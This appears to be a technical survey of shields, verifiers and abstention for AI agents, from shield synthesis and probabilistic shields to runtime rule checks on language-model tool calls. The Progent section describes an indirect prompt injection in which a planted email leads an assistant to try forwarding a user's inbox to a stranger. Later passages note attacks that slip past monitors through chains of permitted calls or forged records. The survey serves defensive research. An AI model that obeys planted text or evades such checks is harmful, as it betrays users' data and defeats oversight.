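# Compositional shielding and abstention in AI agents

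## Shields, verifiers and abstention

A shield sits between an AI agent and its environment and restricts which of the agent's proposed actions the software carries out. It contains a verifier, a procedure that checks each action against a specification. The specification states precisely what must never happen, or what may happen only with a bounded probability. The shield allows actions that the verifier can certify and refuses all others. If the verifier can't certify any of the proposed actions, the system abstains by stopping, asking a person, or handing over to a simpler controller that its operators trust.

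To build a shield, developers need a description of the environment that is good enough to judge the agent's proposals, but they do not need to know how the agent arrives at them. This is especially useful when the agent is a large neural network. Compositional shielding combines guarantees about individual steps, verifiers and agents into a guarantee for a long task or a group of agents.

### The agent loop

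An agent works in a loop. It observes the state of its environment, often only in part, and proposes an action. The software around the agent executes that action, the state changes, and the agent observes again. In reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a reward each round, a number that it learns to maximise by trial and error.

A language-model agent runs the same loop in text. A program gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. The program runs the call and adds the result to the transcript. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) represents the interaction as a trace o₀, α₁, o₁, α₂, o₂, …, where o₀ is the task in plain language, α₁ is the first tool call and o₁ is the environment's response to it. The agent is a function that takes the trace so far and returns a probability for every possible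 next call. The loop ends when the agent issues a call named "done".

In their running example, an agent books a business trip under a company manual that forbids booking before a distance check and flying on routes under 500 km. The same flight booking can therefore be forbidden at step two and allowed at step five. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guard for tool calls written in Lean 4 (a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs), starts from the same problem with orders and refunds. Whether the agent may make a well-formed call can depend on the records in the backend, what the user has already seen, an earlier authorisation, or whether the agent has tried the operation before.

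The verifier needs the agent's history, which for a language-model agent is an ever-growing transcript. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) replaces the transcript with an abstract state, a short list of true-or-false facts that an engineer picks for the application. One such fact might be "the agent holds write permission". The shield reads only these facts, while the language model still reads the whole transcript.

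With that substitution, a shield becomes a map D from abstract states to sets of actions. D(s) is the set of actions the shield permits in state s, and the software executes no others. An action is a type of tool call, split by its arguments where safety depends on them, so deleting a file in one directory can count as a different action from deleting it in another. Baheri and Wei emphasize that this definition doesn't refer to the model, because operators replace their models within months and an argument tied to one model goes out of date when that model is replaced.

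### A file-editing agent

In Baheri and Wei's small test case, an agent edits files on a system with a protected production directory. It has six tools: read, chmod (the Unix command that changes access permissions), write, delete, send and HALT, which passes control to a human and ends the episode safely. Its task is to make one authorised change, a write to production after confirmation. Each read has a 50 per cent chance of obtaining that confirmation, calls misfire 12 per cent of the time, and an episode lasts at most ten executed calls.

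The abstract state records whether the agent is in the protected directory, has write permission, has confirmation, and has already issued a destructive call. These four yes-or-no facts have 16 combinations, so with six tools there are 96 state-action pairs for a shield to allow or block.

The agent can cause harm in two ways. It may use chmod to get into production before it has confirmation and then write or delete, or it may delete something elsewhere and then call send. A plain blacklist of tools handles this badly, because the task requires write, and send does damage in this sandbox only after a deletion. The shield has to permit or forbid a tool depending on the current state.

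A shield also has to look ahead. Each harmful sequence has two steps, and a shield can break it at either one, by refusing the early chmod or by allowing it and refusing the write that follows. In other environments, the shield can't wait until the last step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. By the time anything abnormal is detectable, every remaining action is bad. A verifier therefore judges an action by its immediate effect and by what it makes unavoidable later, which requires some model of how the environment behaves.

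### Before the choice or after it

Alshiekh and colleagues put the shield either before or after the agent's choice of action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at every step, and the agent picks from the list. A post-posed shield lets the agent pick freely, then checks the choice and corrects it if it is unsafe. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) call these pre-shielding and post-shielding in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

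Pre-shields and post-shields have similar formal definitions. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) defines both as taking the history of observations and actions as input. A pre-shield returns a set of permitted actions. A post-shield also takes the agent's chosen action as input and returns either that action or a substitute. A post-shield defined this way must always return an action, so the system can stop only if stopping is one of the actions. Baheri and Wei meet this requirement by including HALT in every D(s).

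The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield is mostly practical. A pre-shield needs an agent that can choose from a restricted set of actions. Several reinforcement-learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes integration easy. A post-shield works with almost any agent because it overwrites bad choices, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that careless overwriting can harm learning. It may slow the agent's exploration, and it can break the link between an action and its reward unless the training procedure credits the reward to the action the shield substituted.

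The same choice exists for language models, applied to text. The token shield of Anand and colleagues masks the tokens (the word fragments that a model emits one at a time) that would spell out an unsafe call, so the model cannot finish writing it. This requires access to the model's next-token probabilities. Their prompt shield, which works without that access, checks the complete call and, if it is unsafe, blocks it and returns advice in place of the tool's output.

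Neither arrangement determines what happens after a refusal. In their experiments, Baheri and Wei sometimes replace a forbidden proposal with HALT immediately. Other times they block it and let the agent try again, but impose HALT on the fourth consecutive refusal. The same guarantee covers both responses because it concerns only the actions that the software executes.

### Enforcing and encouraging

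Most work on making agents behave goes into training. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. A training penalty encourages compliance, but it is added to the rewards, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. It also does not guarantee compliance on inputs outside the training data. A layer that checks, restricts, repairs or rejects each action at run time enforces compliance.

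*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates the difference on a small scale. A simulated drone learns to deliver a package on a grid while avoiding a second drone, which the shield's model treats as actively hostile. Two versions of the learner lose reward for every violation of the specification, and one of them also has a shield. Over five runs, the unshielded learner had collisions before it learned to avoid them, and it ended up earning about as much reward as the shielded one. The shielded learner never violated the specification and converged in a fraction of the time. Its lack of collisions is unsurprising because the designers had given the shield a suitable model of the grid. The faster learning is more interesting, and it happened because the shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the other drone.

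One can of course do both. Training shapes what the agent proposes, and a well-trained agent gives its shield less to refuse.

### Soundness, completeness and the need to abstain

Let Safe(s) be the set of actions that are safe in state s, and D(s) the set that the verifier certifies as safe there. The verifier is sound if, in every state, it certifies only safe actions (D(s) ⊆ Safe(s)), and complete if it certifies all of them (Safe(s) ⊆ D(s)). A failure of soundness is a missed violation, in which the verifier admits an unsafe action, and a failure of completeness is a wrong refusal, in which it rejects a safe one.

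It is easy to make a shield sound or complete if it doesn't have to be both. A shield that permits only HALT in every state is sound, but Baheri and Wei call it "safe and useless". A shield that permits every action is complete but provides no protection.

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how often a lightweight verifier for shell commands accepted invalid commands and refused valid ones. Validity is a weaker property than safety, but a verifier can make the same two kinds of error in checking either. The test set held 9,930 commands for 482 real tools, of which 1,986 were valid. The rest named a program that does not exist, had broken syntax, or used an option that the tool lacks. Two checks, one on syntax and one on whether the program exists, caught half of the invalid commands and refused no valid ones. Adding a third check, which compared each option with a list drawn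 from the tool's help text, raised the share caught to 95.8 per cent. The verifier then also refused 198 valid commands, about 10 per cent, all of which used a real option missing from its list. Althoubi gives the example of "--colour" in the search tool grep, a valid British spelling that such a list may well omit.

Abstract states cause wrong refusals in much the same way. Suppose someone confirms the production write in a chat message, but the fact "has confirmation" records only what the read tool returned. The write is safe, but its transcript maps to the same abstract state as one in which nobody confirmed anything. The verifier receives identical input in both cases, so it has to give the same verdict. Certifying both writes would be unsound, so a sound verifier must refuse both, including the confirmed one. Changing the verifier can't fix this, because the abstract state omits the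 chat confirmation.

Missing data has a similar effect. Baheri and Wei build their shield from logs of earlier runs. If the logs never show an action in a given state, the shield blocks it there whenever it could lead to harm. When a shield has information about only part of the state, computing exactly which actions are safe may be infeasible, so its builders settle for a smaller set.

Alshiekh and colleagues nevertheless require both properties of a shield. They call them safety and minimum interference, which means that the shield forbids only actions that could endanger safe behaviour. They can require both because they measure both against a given abstraction of the environment. A shield can often be complete relative to a model but rarely relative to the world, and a designer who has to give up one of the two properties will normally give up completeness.

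Many wrong refusals cost only a detour, since the agent picks another action and carries on. Abstention becomes unavoidable when the gap swallows every useful option, so that D(s) is empty or contains nothing except the safe stop although Safe(s) has more in it. Generating more candidates makes this rarer. *VACS* (2026), a shield for groups of reasoning agents, generates several candidate steps, discards those that fail the verifier and ranks the remainder, but if every candidate fails there is nothing left to rank. A sound verifier cannot then let the most plausible one through, because soundness rules out exactly that kind of guess. (Althoubi uses the word differently: a verifier that "abstains" on an ambiguous option lets the command run, perhaps with a warning. In shielding, abstention means that no uncertified action runs.)

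In a worse case, Safe(s) itself is empty. Könighofer and colleagues point out that no shield then exists, and that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement, if possible. Baheri and Wei exclude this case by assuming that HALT is always available and harmless. That assumption is plausible for a file system, but not for a drone in mid-air, which has to find somewhere to land.

### Where the idea comes from

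In 1987 Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, described a process as a generator of event sequences, controlled by a supervisor that can disable some events but cannot force any. They showed that deciding whether a suitable supervisor exists reduces to finding the largest controllable set of legal sequences, so their approach already aimed to forbid as little as possible. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, defined the problem of automatically constructing a shield for reactive systems, which respond continuously to inputs, and tested a method on two hardware benchmarks. They expected it to scale because the critical properties of a complex system tend to be few and fairly easy to specify, a premise that is less secure when the rules come from a long company manual. In 2017 Alshiekh and colleagues adopted the idea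 for reinforcement learning, crediting Bloem's group. Anand and colleagues have since applied it to tool calls, while Baheri and Wei return to the older vocabulary, describing their shield as a supervisory controller around a black-box decision maker.

How useful a shield is to the people who run an agent behind it depends on what exactly the verifier certifies, what the system does when it can certify nothing, and how much useful work that prevents.

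## Computing admissible actions from a model

The simplest model that lets a verifier look ahead gives, for every state s and action a, the set Post(s, a) of possible next states. This set often contains more than one state, because the wind, another driver or a misfiring tool call can also affect what happens. The model doesn't have to give the likelihood of each outcome. An algorithm can use this model and the set F of states that do not violate the specification to compute the permitted actions D(s) for every state before the agent takes its first step. Researchers call this computation shield synthesis.

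### A game against the environment

Synthesis treats the environment as the opponent in an infinite two-player game. On each turn, the agent's side picks an action a in the current state s, and the environment picks one of the outcomes in Post(s, a). The agent's side loses as soon as play leaves F. A strategy that wins against every choice the environment could make also wins against the choices it does make, so the result holds even if the environment is not adversarial.

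The algorithm starts with F and deletes states from it. In each pass it deletes every state in which each action has at least one outcome outside the set that remains. A deletion can doom other states that depended on the deleted one, so the passes repeat until one of them deletes nothing:

W₀ = F

Wᵢ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wᵢ : some action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ}

With finitely many states the sequence must stop, and it stops at a set W that another pass leaves unchanged, a fixed point. W is the winning set. The shield then permits exactly the actions whose every possible outcome stays in it:

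D(s) = {a : Post(s, a) ⊆ W}

Every state in W has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads back into W, so the agent never runs out of them. After i passes, the remaining states are those from which the agent can stay safe for i more steps, whatever the environment does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same calculation as adding dangerous states to a set, working backwards from the unsafe ones, and notes that it takes time proportional to the size of the graph of states and transitions.

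### Braking by hand

In a simple example, a vehicle approaches a wall with gap d and speed v, both whole numbers. It can keep its speed, so the gap shrinks by v, or it can brake, which lowers v by 1 (never below 0) before the gap shrinks by the new speed. The vehicle crashes when the gap reaches 0, so F contains the states with d ≥ 1.

At d = 3 and v = 2, keeping speed gives d = 1 and v = 2. The vehicle has not crashed yet, so a check that looks one step ahead admits the action. But a crash is now unavoidable, because even braking to v = 1 reduces the gap to 0. The shield therefore permits only braking at d = 3 and v = 2. This gives d = 2 and v = 1, and a second braking step stops the vehicle with the gap still at 2.

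With a top speed of 3, the algorithm deletes all the unsafe states in two passes. The first pass deletes (d, v) = (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3), where even braking causes an immediate crash. The second deletes (3, 3), because braking there leads to (1, 2), which the first pass deleted.

| Speed | Smallest gap in F | After the first pass | After the second pass (W) | Smallest gap at which the shield permits keeping speed |
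|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Braking from speed v to a stop uses (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 of the gap, so for any top speed the winning set consists of the states with d > v(v − 1)/2.

So far, each action has had only one possible outcome in each state. Suppose the road slopes downhill in places, so that a vehicle trying to keep its speed may gain 1 instead, up to the limit of 3. W stays the same because braking still works. But at speed 2, the shield now permits keeping speed only if the gap is at least 7, rather than 4, because the vehicle might end the step at speed 3 and need the longer braking distance. The shield requires this extra distance even if such slopes are rare.

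### Why there is only one most permissive shield

If two sets of safe states each have the property that every state has an action that always leads back into the set, their union has it too, because each state can use the same action as before. The union of all such sets is therefore the largest one. The deletion procedure finds exactly this set, because it never deletes a state that belongs to any such set.

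Any other shield that keeps the agent safe for ever and always leaves it a permitted action can only permit actions that lead into W. D already permits all of those, so it is the unique most permissive shield. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, rely on this uniqueness and point out that it fails for other kinds of requirement, such as liveness, the demand that something good eventually happens. A drone that must eventually deliver its parcel may wait for any finite time but not for ever, so there is no largest set of permissions that ensures delivery.

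Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far, allowing it would create some probability of a violation whatever the agent did next. The real environment may well be less dangerous.

### The first shielded learners

Many rules concern sequences of events, which a set of safe states can't express directly. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a controller that runs a 100-litre water tank. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. They translate these rules into an automaton, a state machine that records, among other things, how long the valve has held its current setting. Pairing the automaton's states with those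 of the tank model gives a game with 602 states, in which the algorithm can treat the three-second rule like any other.

The resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve stays open for three seconds and can add 6 litres, enough to fill the tank if it already holds 94. If the real tank ever behaves in a way its model excludes, the game counts as won from then on, so the guarantee no longer applies.

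The 2017 experiments were small and are now mostly of historical interest. Alshiekh and colleagues shielded a robot in two grid worlds, a simulated car driving round a block, the water tank and the Atari submarine game Seaquest. Synthesis took two seconds or less for the grids, the car and the tank, partly because the shields needed little information. The car's position and heading varied continuously, for example, but its shield used only which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.

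The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In the tank, shielded and unshielded learners both reached an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions), but the shielded ones got there much sooner. In Seaquest, the shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing needlessly without rescued divers, but the score was about the same as without the shield. In the larger grid, only one learner found the best path. It submitted a ranking of three actions, from which the shield took the first safe one, and was not penalized for the actions the shield rejected.

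As with the delivery drone, the absence of violations follows from the model, so the experiments mainly show how restricting actions affects learning. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to real-time systems by solving the same kind of game with continuous clocks, and applies it to a platoon of cars.

### Permitting a small risk

Suppose the vehicle's brakes sometimes fail, leaving its speed unchanged. Whether they fail once in a hundred attempts or once in a billion, the environment in the game can make them fail every time. The winning set therefore shrinks to the states in which the vehicle is already stationary.

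To do better, a shield needs probabilities. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model that gives a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each next state s′. From it one can compute Vₕ(s), the smallest achievable probability of reaching a bad state within h steps. Vₕ is 1 in bad states. In all others V₀ is 0, and for h of at least 1

Vₕ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The sum for one particular action is that action's risk, on the assumption that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon h. The horizon is usually finite because a small risk that recurs at every step becomes a near certainty in the long run.

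The shield in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares these risks with a fixed threshold ε. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) uses a relative threshold instead. Its δ-shield permits an action if δ times the action's risk is no greater than the smallest risk available in that state. It permits only the safest actions when δ = 1 and every action when δ = 0.

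The vehicle with unreliable brakes shows how the two rules differ. At d = 4 and v = 2, braking carries a risk of about 0.02 per cent and keeping speed about 2 per cent. A fixed threshold of 5 per cent permits both. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5, which tolerates at most twice the smallest risk, blocks keeping speed. At d = 1 and v = 2, a crash is certain whatever the vehicle does. The fixed threshold then permits no action, so the system needs a fallback. The δ-shield's relative threshold always permits at least one action, however dangerous, and here it permits both because their risks are equal.

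*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests fixed thresholds, with a horizon of 20 steps, on a simulated drone delivering a package past buildings in wind that blows it off course with a probability of 5 per cent. With ε = 0, which allows no risk, the drone learned to fly all the way round a building. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and earned a higher final reward than either the unshielded drone or the drone with ε = 0.

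But ε does not bound the risk of the whole flight. At every step, the shield evaluates the available actions as if the agent will act safely from then on. The same article gives an example in which the probability of harm within four steps stays below 10 per cent only if the agent takes a certain risky action at most once. The shield allows that action at every step, because safe behaviour afterwards would always be possible. An agent that takes it every time therefore violates the specification, even though the shield allowed each action. δ-shields have the same weakness.

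Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no probabilistic shield can offer everything that the classical shield does. In their counterexample, chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the specification allows disaster with a probability of at most one half. A policy that chooses disaster only in the first state is safe, and so is one that chooses it only in the second. A shield that permits both policies must also permit the policy that chooses disaster in both states, which always ends in disaster, because at run time the shield sees only the state that the agent reached. There is therefore no single most permissive safe shield, unlike in the classical game, where combining two safe sets of permissions keeps the agent safe.

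The remaining options are compromises. Heck and colleagues define a pessimistic shield, which is based on the worst case for unseen branches, and an optimistic one, which is based on the best case and tightens only when the agent has used up its allowed risk. In their tests, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as a classical shield, while the optimistic one blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and gave a weaker guarantee. A third kind, which they call saturated, falls between the two. A saturated shield is safe, but permitting any further policy would make it unsafe. An MDP usually has many saturated shields. Heck and colleagues approach one gradually by adding permissions for particular histories taken from a log or from the running system. The shield is safe throughout and ends up considerably more permissive than the alternatives, but it may need a very large collection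 of histories.

These methods assume the probabilities are known. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates them while the agent explores and recomputes the shield along the way. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead replaces each probability with a set of possible values.

### Looking ahead from the current state

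A shield computed in advance covers every state, including the many the agent will never visit. An online shield analyses only what can happen from the current state. In Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, the agent makes decisions only at certain points, as a warehouse robot does at the end of a corridor. While the robot travels down the corridor, the shield builds a small MDP of everything the robot and the other machines could do within a finite horizon. It computes the risk of each option at the next junction and blocks those whose risk exceeds a relative threshold. If another machine commits to a route in the meantime, the shield can repeat the calculation without that uncertainty.

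They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, every computation finished in under a second. Könighofer and colleagues cite about six hours for computing a shield in advance in a comparable setting with a horizon of only 10. Online computation time barely changed with longer snakes, even though they allow vastly more positions, but it grew exponentially with the horizon. Close to 30 steps, the average rose above ten seconds and the worst cases took minutes.

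With a horizon of 15, the shielded player won about 96 per cent of games and the unshielded one about 54 per cent. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of shielding. The learner's only input feature was its distance to the next apple, so the unshielded player had little chance of learning to avoid the other snake.

A finite horizon can also miss a trap. After i passes of the deletion algorithm, the remaining states are safe for i steps. An online shield that forbids all risk stops after some finite number of passes, while the full algorithm continues to the fixed point. For the braking vehicle with reliable brakes, a shield must look ahead v steps to detect that keeping speed v is fatal. The one-step check therefore failed at speed 2, and a two-step check would fail at speed 3.

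Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this limit in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* and add others. The computation has no guaranteed maximum time, so the agent must be able to wait for it. If every step is a decision, there is almost no time to compute, and the small MDPs are no longer small. They also trained a stronger learner, a deep neural network, and examined the policies it learned. In most of their experiments, policies learned behind a shield behaved less safely than those learned without one, even when the shield gave negative rewards for the actions it blocked. An operator who trains an agent behind a shield should therefore expect to keep the shield on afterwards.

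### When the specification changes

A robot in unfamiliar territory discovers obstacles as it moves, and each discovery changes what it has to avoid. Corsi and colleagues divide the region around their robot into grid cells, any of which may hold an obstacle. Their coarsest grid has 400 cells, so preparing a shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games. Solving a game from scratch at every step is possible but slow.

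One method computes a shield in advance for an obstacle in each cell, then combines the relevant shields at run time. If the robot sees obstacles in two cells, it may take only the actions that both cells' shields permit. This intersection includes every safe action because each shield is the most permissive one for its own obstacle. The intersection can be empty, for example when one shield permits only a swerve to the left and the other only a swerve to the right. The method deletes such states and runs the fixed-point algorithm again on what remains. This is faster than starting over because the earlier computation has already ruled out many transitions.

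The robot also needs a safe way to change from one shield to the next, since an obstacle could be just beyond its field of view. Corsi and colleagues put an imaginary fence around the visible area, so that each shield keeps the robot inside the area it was computed for. When the robot moves, it adopts the new shield only if that shield covers its current position. Otherwise it keeps the old one. They prove that this keeps the robot safe and always leaves it an action, as long as the obstacles don't move.

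In simulation, preparation took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Corsi and colleagues compared their method with full recomputation on 70 random navigation problems for each grid. Their method was almost always faster, by up to five times on the finest grid. It took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, which is still slow for a simulated robot with a time step of 0.1 seconds. There were no collisions, as the proof guarantees. Some robots got stuck, which no safety specification rules out.

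### What synthesis costs

The fixed-point algorithm takes little computation relative to the size of its model, but the model can be very large. A state assigns a value to each variable, so every new variable multiplies the number of states. With n variables of k values each, there are kⁿ states. The file-editing agent's four yes-or-no facts give 16 states, but forty such facts would give more than a trillion. The automaton for the specification multiplies the number of states again, as does each additional agent in the environment.

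Jansen and colleagues keep the model small by leaving out whatever does not affect safety. In their versions of Pac-Man and a warehouse simulation, the agent earns rewards for collecting tokens. Each token is either present or collected, so tracking E tokens multiplies the number of states by 2ᴱ. Because tokens do not affect collisions, the shield's model can omit them while the learner still pursues them. Omitting them shrank the models by at least ten orders of magnitude. Compact data structures also help by representing large sets of states as logical formulas instead of listing each state. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best methods can handle billions of states, which may still fall far short of what real applications need.

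Physical systems pose a further difficulty because position and speed vary continuously, while the algorithm needs a finite grid. Corsi and colleagues permit an action in a grid cell only if it is safe from every point in that cell. Their shields are therefore sound, but coarse cells make them refuse some safe actions, and each shield is the most permissive one only for its grid. Finer cells reduce these wrong refusals but require more computation. For a robot with three state variables, the finest grid had roughly four times as many state cells as the coarsest, and the time for synthesis alone rose from 1 minute to more than 9.

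For the file-editing agent, synthesis would take almost no time because there are so few states and HALT makes a one-step check sufficient. The hard part is obtaining the input, Post(s, a). In a grid world or a vehicle model, it follows more or less directly from the rules or the physics, but the engineer has no ready-made list of everything that a shell command or a call to a booking system might do.

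## Checking tool calls against written rules

Even when engineers cannot list everything a tool call might do, they can often say which calls the agent must not make. Most verifiers for language-model agents therefore check each proposed call against written rules, and sometimes against earlier calls. They do not compute what could happen after the call.

This is enough for many software agents because, unlike with the braking vehicle, refusing an action leaves things as they were. The verifier can allow earlier calls and block only the one that would complete a violation, such as sending an email.

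### One call through a verifier

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an email assistant. The user asks the assistant to carry out a to-do list emailed by Alice, which says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack. One of those recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The assistant follows this instruction and proposes a send_email call. An attack that redirects an agent through text it reads is called indirect prompt injection.

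Progent sits between the agent and its tools and intercepts the call before it runs. The call is structured data, so Progent can easily extract its arguments. Here the tool is send_email, the recipient is the stranger's address and the body is the inbox. Progent then checks these arguments against the conditions in each rule for that tool, trying "forbid" rules before "allow" rules. The first rule that matches determines whether Progent allows the call, and if none matches, Progent blocks it.

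At this point in the run, the policy has rules for searching and reading emails, looking up Slack details, and posting to Slack if the recipient is the user. It has none for send_email, so Progent refuses the call. It returns an error message with the reason, and the agent goes on to post the summary. A rule can also specify a different response, such as ending the run or asking the user.

### Rules on single calls

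In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For example, a rule can trigger on a bank transfer, check whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, request confirmation. The checks are ordinary Python functions, so they can also handle arguments less structured than an email address. For an agent that writes programs, one check searches the source code for requests to websites outside an approved list.

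AgentSpec and Progent have opposite defaults. AgentSpec intervenes only if all of a rule's conditions hold, so it allows a call that no rule covers, while Progent blocks it. A forgotten rule therefore tends to cause a missed violation in AgentSpec and a wrong refusal in Progent.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, using rules they had written for those categories. According to their table, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories the rules flagged nothing, because the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those two categories, the rules flagged 91 per cent of the programs, consistent with the "over 90%" in the abstract. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let those run.

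In a second test, a household robot stopped completing any hazardous tasks, while its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. The checks took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. These are good results for rules that fit the test cases, but they are weaker evidence of how well the checks would handle risks the rules were not written for.

Nobody can write a policy by hand for every request a user might make, so Progent has a language model draft one from the request before the agent reads any outside text. The model may propose changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, then searches each tool for arguments that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. If there are none, the new policy only narrows the old one and takes effect at once. Otherwise, someone has to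 approve it.

In the email example, adding the Slack tools after reading the to-do list is an expansion the task requires. Adding send_email because of the planted instruction would also be an expansion. The solver detects both but cannot determine which is legitimate, so whoever approves expansions must decide.

Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injections planted in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. On ASB, another injection benchmark, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. In these main experiments the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check prevented nothing. The improvement came from the language model's choice of rules and their strict enforcement. The first policy, without any updates, reduced the AgentDojo figure to 2.5 per cent.

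*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that use only permitted calls. For example, if the agent may buy any of several products, a seller's planted text can still steer it towards one.

### Rules over the history

The file-editing agent may write to production only after confirmation, so the write call alone doesn't show whether it is allowed. A developer can program this dependence into an AgentSpec check, which has access to earlier steps. Temporal logic expresses it in the rule itself. The symbol □ means "at every step" and ◆ means "at some earlier step". For production files f, the rule is

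□ ∀f (write(f) → ◆ confirmed(f))

In words, whenever the agent writes to a production file, it must already have received confirmation for that file. To enforce this, a monitor keeps a list of confirmed files and consults it at each proposed write. Suppose the agent proposes the following calls:

| Step | Proposed call | Files confirmed so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the change request (returns no confirmation) | None | Allow |
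| 2 | chmod on the production directory | None | Allow |
| 3 | Write to file A | None | Refuse |
| 4 | Read the change request again (returns confirmation for A) | None | Allow |
| 5 | Write to file A | A | Allow |
| 6 | Write to file B | A | Refuse |

The calls at steps 3 and 5 are identical, but the verdicts differ because of step 4. The rule allows the early chmod and stops the harmful sequence at the write. Step 6 shows why it helps to name the file, since a shield that recorded only "has confirmation" would have to treat the writes to A and B alike.

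A rule can also set a time limit, for example by requiring confirmation within the past 24 hours. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) write such rules in metric first-order temporal logic, which can refer to both data and elapsed time, and check them with an existing program called MonPoly. In a log they made up, MonPoly accepts a data export 12 hours after the user's consent and flags the same export after 48 hours. *VIGIL* (2026) instead translates temporal rules over a finite trace into formulas for an SMT solver.

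### Temporal monitors on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well temporal rules detect real attacks on agents. They applied MonPoly and an equivalent checker of their own to agent runs that other researchers had recorded. Five general rules each required an approval before one type of risky action: destroying data, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration.

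In AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o with no defence in place, at least one rule fired in 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks, or 70.1 per cent. On STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from chains of individually harmless calls, the rules flagged the final harmful step in 71.8 per cent of attacks. But the rules also fired on 36 of AgentDojo's 123 harmless runs, or 29.3 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate is wide, from 22 to 38 per cent, because there were so few harmless runs.

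The false alarms occur because AgentDojo's user states the task once and the agent then works alone, so the user never has a chance to approve an action. Without approvals, the rules were just a list of risky action types, and a keyword filter would have given the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where attackers and honest users both move money, the rules flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of harmless runs. In STAC, users can reply during a run, but only 3 of the 483 chains contained an approval before the harmful step. Neither collection has timestamps, so neither can be used to test rules with time limits.

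The benchmark τ-bench requires agents to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. Of 1,980 recorded runs, 52.5 per cent contained permission before the change. τ-bench has no labelled attacks, however, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would detect.

The rules worked better where the recordings contained a useful history. For example, an agent might read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money in two banking runs. In the first it pays a supplier who appears among the past transactions, and in the second it pays an account that appears only in an email. A rule that flags transfers to payees missing from earlier account data would flag only the second payment. Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule cut false alarms from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless banking runs, but it also reduced detection from 79 to 70 per cent of successful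 attacks. The false-alarm figures come from only 25 runs. In a larger set of 700 harmless runs by many models, the rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

Applying a rule of this kind requires knowing where each value came from (its provenance). The recordings identify a recipient or payee in only 39 per cent of AgentDojo runs and 58 per cent of STAC chains, and they don't mark which sources are trustworthy. An attacker can also get a false value accepted by planting text that imitates a genuine record, unless the monitor accepts values only from lookups that the agent itself made.

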